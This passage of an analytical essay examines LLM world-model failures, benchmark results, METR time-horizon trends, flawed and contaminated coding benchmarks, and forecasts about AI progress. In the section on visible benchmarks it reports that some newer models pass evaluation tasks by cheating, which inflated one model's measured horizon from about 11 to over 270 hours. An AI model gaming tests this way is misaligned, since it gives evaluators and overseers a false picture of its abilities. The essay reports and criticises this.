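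Chen and colleagues score separately whether events happened and whether they happened in the right relation to one another, for example with causes before effects. Suppose a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. If a model has the gate open without the courier handing over the card, they would count the missing handover as an error even though the final state is correct.

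Their benchmark has 37 cases. In 31 of them the model runs a story, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest version supplies the types of object, the objects themselves and what each can do. In the middle version the model has to construct the abilities, and in the hardest it starts with only a map. Scores fell as the ready-made structure disappeared. The average pass rate on causal relations dropped from 68.3% in the easiest version to 35.6% in the hardest, where it was the weakest component for every model. (An event that never happens presumably also fails the relations it belongs to, so some of this drop may come from missing events.)

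The other six cases test prediction. Chen and colleagues score them with F1, which combines the share of real changes that a model predicted with the share of its predictions that were right. A perfect score is 1. When models had the rules but had to predict successive stretches of time without seeing the real outcomes, F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.44. This looks like a failure of state tracking, because the rules were in the prompt. When models saw the real outcome after each action, F1 hardly fell, even with only brief descriptions of the rules. No model reached an F1 of 0.25 when predicting the state 48 time units ahead.

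A more dramatic result is less convincing. F1 was between 0.03 and 0.15 when models got only a general description of the rules and no feedback. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that models rely on written rules and haven't mastered how the world works. But the descriptions left out details that determine the exact values, so even a perfect reasoner could not have derived every value.

The benchmark also can't show how much the best models of 2026 have improved. It didn't include Astra or Opus 5, and half of the eight models tested were "Flash" versions, which developers build to be fast and cheap. The researchers tested five of the eight on only nine cases, which they had selected because those cases separated the first three models well. An LLM judged which events had happened. Model size had no clear effect either. Qwen 3.8 Max did better than Qwen 3.8 Flash at running stories, but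 GLM 5.3 did worse than GLM 5.3 Flash.

Chen and colleagues argue that they can rule out an explanation that mattered for Astra, the harness. When they moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a different harness, its score for completed events barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.747. They conclude that the weakness lies in the models. However, their test carries the record of earlier commands and results forward by design, so changing the harness doesn't show what would happen if a model gained or lost its memory.

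### World models written as code

A model can also write the rules of a world as a program, which then applies the rules and stores the state. Otherwise, the network has to work out the new state itself after every change, and it can lose track of something at each step. A program that moves a knight correctly once will also do so on move 60. The network still has to get the rules right, but a mistake in a rule will recur whenever the rule is applied, which makes it easier to find if there is something to check the program against.

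Astra did this when ARC Prize let it run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that predict one step, systems that simulate many steps, and systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail. The program that checked predictions gave Astra what it needed to be the third kind of system.

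Other harnesses use the same idea. *Schema* (2026) tests agents that write programs to discover how the 25 public games work. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own scores, a system called DreamTeam reached 38.1% on the public games in May 2026 by building a runnable world model and revising it as it played. A general-purpose agent with memory and code tools scored 5.2% that month, so having code tools was not enough to score well.

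In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't check its program against the world. They described nine simple games in words and had five LLMs formalise each game three times. Each formalisation had to list the players, the possible states, the actions, the probability of each outcome and what each player can observe. The researchers then compared it with a version they had written.

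Of the 135 game models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference that an LLM reproduced, and precision is the share of the LLM's game model that the reference justified.

| LLM | Exact matches out of 27 | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
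| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The mean F1 was 0.366 over all valid game models, but only about 0.2 when exact matches are excluded. Most errors were additions. In one bidding game with two possible bids, Opus 5 introduced four, although the instructions prohibited inventing amounts, and produced a model with 101 states.

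The ranking is a reason not to treat these numbers as a measure of understanding. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, got the most exact matches, and Opus 5, which had led ARC-AGI-3 in July, got the fewest. The researchers had switched reasoning off, which probably hurt the newer models most. Their comparison also penalises a model that splits one state into two, even if both versions describe the same game, and it covers only three steps. Agreement varied more between games than between LLMs, and Djaffal and colleagues suspect that some games allow several reasonable formalisations. Many of the mismatches may not be errors, though the invented bids clearly are.

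Code therefore solves only part of the problem. Marcus traces many LLM errors to the lack of an explicit world model, and a program that an LLM writes is an explicit world model, with a state that anyone can inspect. The program prevents errors that come from losing track of the state, but the LLM can still get the rules wrong. In a game, the next move can reveal such a mistake, but many of Djaffal and colleagues' other scenarios offer no such test. In one, a robot has to arrange the seating for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host asks for mixed tables, and a member of staff privately tells the robot that the venue prefers separate ones. Qwen's model of the situation had five possible endings and GPT-5.6 Sol's had two, and running the programs can't show which is more accurate.

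## What capability trends predict about the remaining errors

The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, comes mainly from software tasks, because a program can check most software but not work such as a seating plan for a corporate dinner. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled professionals on the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

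Horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long.

Even the trend is less exact than it looks on a chart. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026). In a clarification METR published that month, one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

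A 50% success rate is too low for most uses, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview it is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In Metavert's table of six recent models, the 80% horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR finds that the two grow at similar rates, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking.

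### Small error rates over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. A model that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 99% finishes without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that figure rises to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never fixes one. Fixing errors makes a large difference. A model that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors also succeeds about 90% of the time.

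METR's data allow a rough check of the other assumption. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so models fail at short tasks more often than a constant error rate would imply.

METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Much of the failure is on particular tasks, where another attempt doesn't help. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 33 of 53 models were also wrong all ten times.

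### What the curve predicts for short questions

One can extend METR's curve to tasks far shorter than anyone uses it for. A note on modelling choices by METR (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $T_p$ is the length of task at which a model succeeds with probability $p$, $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's data file, Mythos Preview's horizons are 17.4 and 3.1 hours, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

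| Success rate | Task length on METR's curve | Task length if the risk were equal in every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 1.5 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

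Rearranging the formula gives the odds of failure on a task of length $t$:

$$\frac{1-p}{p} = \left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{\beta}$$

Each time $h$ doubles, the odds of failure on any given task fall by a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. With a doubling every 129 days, failures on a short task would become ten times rarer in about a year and a half, and so would simple errors if they followed the same curve.

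There is good reason to think these errors don't follow the formula. It treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, but length isn't what makes the car wash question hard. GPT-5.4's 50% and 80% time horizons are 5.7 hours and 54 minutes, so the formula predicts that it will fail about one in 300 questions that take a person ten seconds. On CORE-100, the paired questions about couches, lamps and car washes, it was wrong about one time in five. The comparison is a little unfair, since METR fitted its curve to software tasks and CORE-100 was designed to expose this kind of error. But the failure rate is about 60 times what the curve predicts, so a rising time horizon is weak evidence that such errors are disappearing at the same rate.

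*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, concludes that METR's published figures overstate what models can do with 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and METR's method doesn't model this variation.

### Reliability in real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate depended heavily on the type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

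In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used the same kind of data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long its contractors take. The contractors are new to the code they work on, and by one estimate that Naam mentions, an expert in the field could need as little as a tenth of the time. His OpenAI figure also includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times, and many of these failures will have nothing to do with world models.

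OpenAI's and Naam's figures are compatible. An agent can double its success rate on three-hour tasks by mastering some kinds of work while remaining unreliable at other kinds that take half an hour, and the average alone wouldn't show this.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff found none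 of the results useful.

### When developers can see the test

A visible benchmark can distort a trend in several ways, and two coding benchmarks show most of them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

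OpenAI had engineers examine the 138 benchmark problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. The faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. This slow progress may have been due more to faulty problems than to the limits of the models.

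Contamination raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for six percentage points of its score. In one case, the model's written reasoning included details it recalled from release notes, which named a parameter the hidden tests required. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI found some recall of this kind in every model it tested, including one from Anthropic. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

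OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken and an AI-assisted review judged 200 broken, about 30% of the total.

A model that passes 80.3% must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks. Some are easy to pass because their tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the human reviewers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. On other broken tasks, models may have guessed unstated requirements or known them from training. Better coding surely accounts for some of the 57-point rise, but we can't tell how much.

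Training on new problems similar to a benchmark's can also make progress look more general than it is. Comparing scores on equally hard public and private versions of the same test over time would help reveal this. ARC-AGI-3 has public and private games, but the private ones are harder. OpenAI's two audits don't include such a comparison.

Some newer models also pass tasks by cheating. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

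### The case for expecting errors to fade

Alexander's 66% chance of a model with few or no embarrassing errors before 2030 now looks modest beside some other forecasts. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) collected several. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that a naive reading of some evidence would imply extreme superintelligence within a year. Systems that powerful would presumably make few simple errors, though the forecasts aren't about such errors.

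In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speedup factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months.

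Outsiders can't check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement. This suggests that progress on world-model failures will be uneven. Faster training on checkable tasks should help models avoid illegal chess moves, which a program can detect, sooner than it helps them notice unstated requirements in a request for advice.

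People who expect fast progress can point to forecasts that turned out too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts had on three earlier benchmarks. (A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different ones between them.)

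In a survey in the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave an even chance by 2028. At METR's doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 3.1 to eight hours by about October 2026, so both groups expected a sharp slowdown.

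Some forecasts have been accurate or too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. Cotra found, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that her own had been somewhat too high. Her forecasts for 2026 were too low, and within about a month a post on the blog called those for software engineering "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

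These records all concern scores on published tests. An expert whose forecast is too low may have underestimated either the models or the effort developers would put into that test. Only underestimating the models would be a reason to expect fewer errors on questions that nobody has prepared for.

### Marcus and LeCun

Marcus thinks LLMs lack a reliable world model, so he expects each correction to leave more errors to find, and so far he has kept finding them. But later models have solved most of the examples he once offered as signs of a deep problem, and his new examples have become more elaborate.

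He forecasts that failures in image models will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he doesn't limit how many prompts a critic may try, so the forecast could come true even if the errors become much rarer.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that human-level AI needs a different architecture. One of his arguments uses the same arithmetic as the 100-step task. If every token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

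$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

which approaches zero as answers get longer. Reasoning models are good evidence against this version of the argument. They often write thousands of tokens and usually do better for it. With $e$ at just 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. Either fatal errors are much rarer than that or, more plausibly, models repair many of them along the way.

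LeCun also argues that written language contains too little of what people and animals learn about the physical world by watching and acting in it. He proposes systems that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract description of what comes next, and then use those predictions to plan. Such a system would have a world model by design, whereas an LLM has to form one as a by-product of predicting text.

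One of Yann LeCun's predictions was clearly wrong. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this correctly. They could have learned the answer partly from people discussing his example, but GPT-6 Astra's success in hidden games with unstated rules is harder to explain that way. LeCun could reply that those games are small, closed worlds, and that robots and video models still struggle with the real world. The obvious test of his proposal is to compare a system of the kind he advocates with an LLM in situations new to both, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

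### Forecasts with a date

Few forecasts with a date and clear criteria are about simple errors. One that comes close is about how well models reason without writing out any steps (no chain of thought, or "no-CoT"). *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that the 50% horizon for such answers would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on the same tasks and estimated its horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Astra passed the 2028 forecast within months and may have reached the later one too.

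This result is more relevant to world-model failures than the ordinary time horizon. Astra improved most on tasks that need several steps in a row, including chained look-ups like those Wang's transformers needed very long training to learn, and on Sally-Anne questions, where the model has to keep a character's false belief about an object's location separate from the facts. A model that can do this without writing anything down may also start fewer answers with the wrong "Yes" or "No". But the tasks were similar to ones developers already use, so they can't show how often Astra fails on new kinds of questions.

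A better forecast would set the sampling method in advance. Suppose an independent tester wrote 1,000 questions after a model's release that an adult can each answer in about ten seconds, and published every result. If the model made no errors, one could be 95% confident that its true error rate on such questions was below 0.3%. METR's curve already predicts an error rate of about 0.3% for GPT-5.4.
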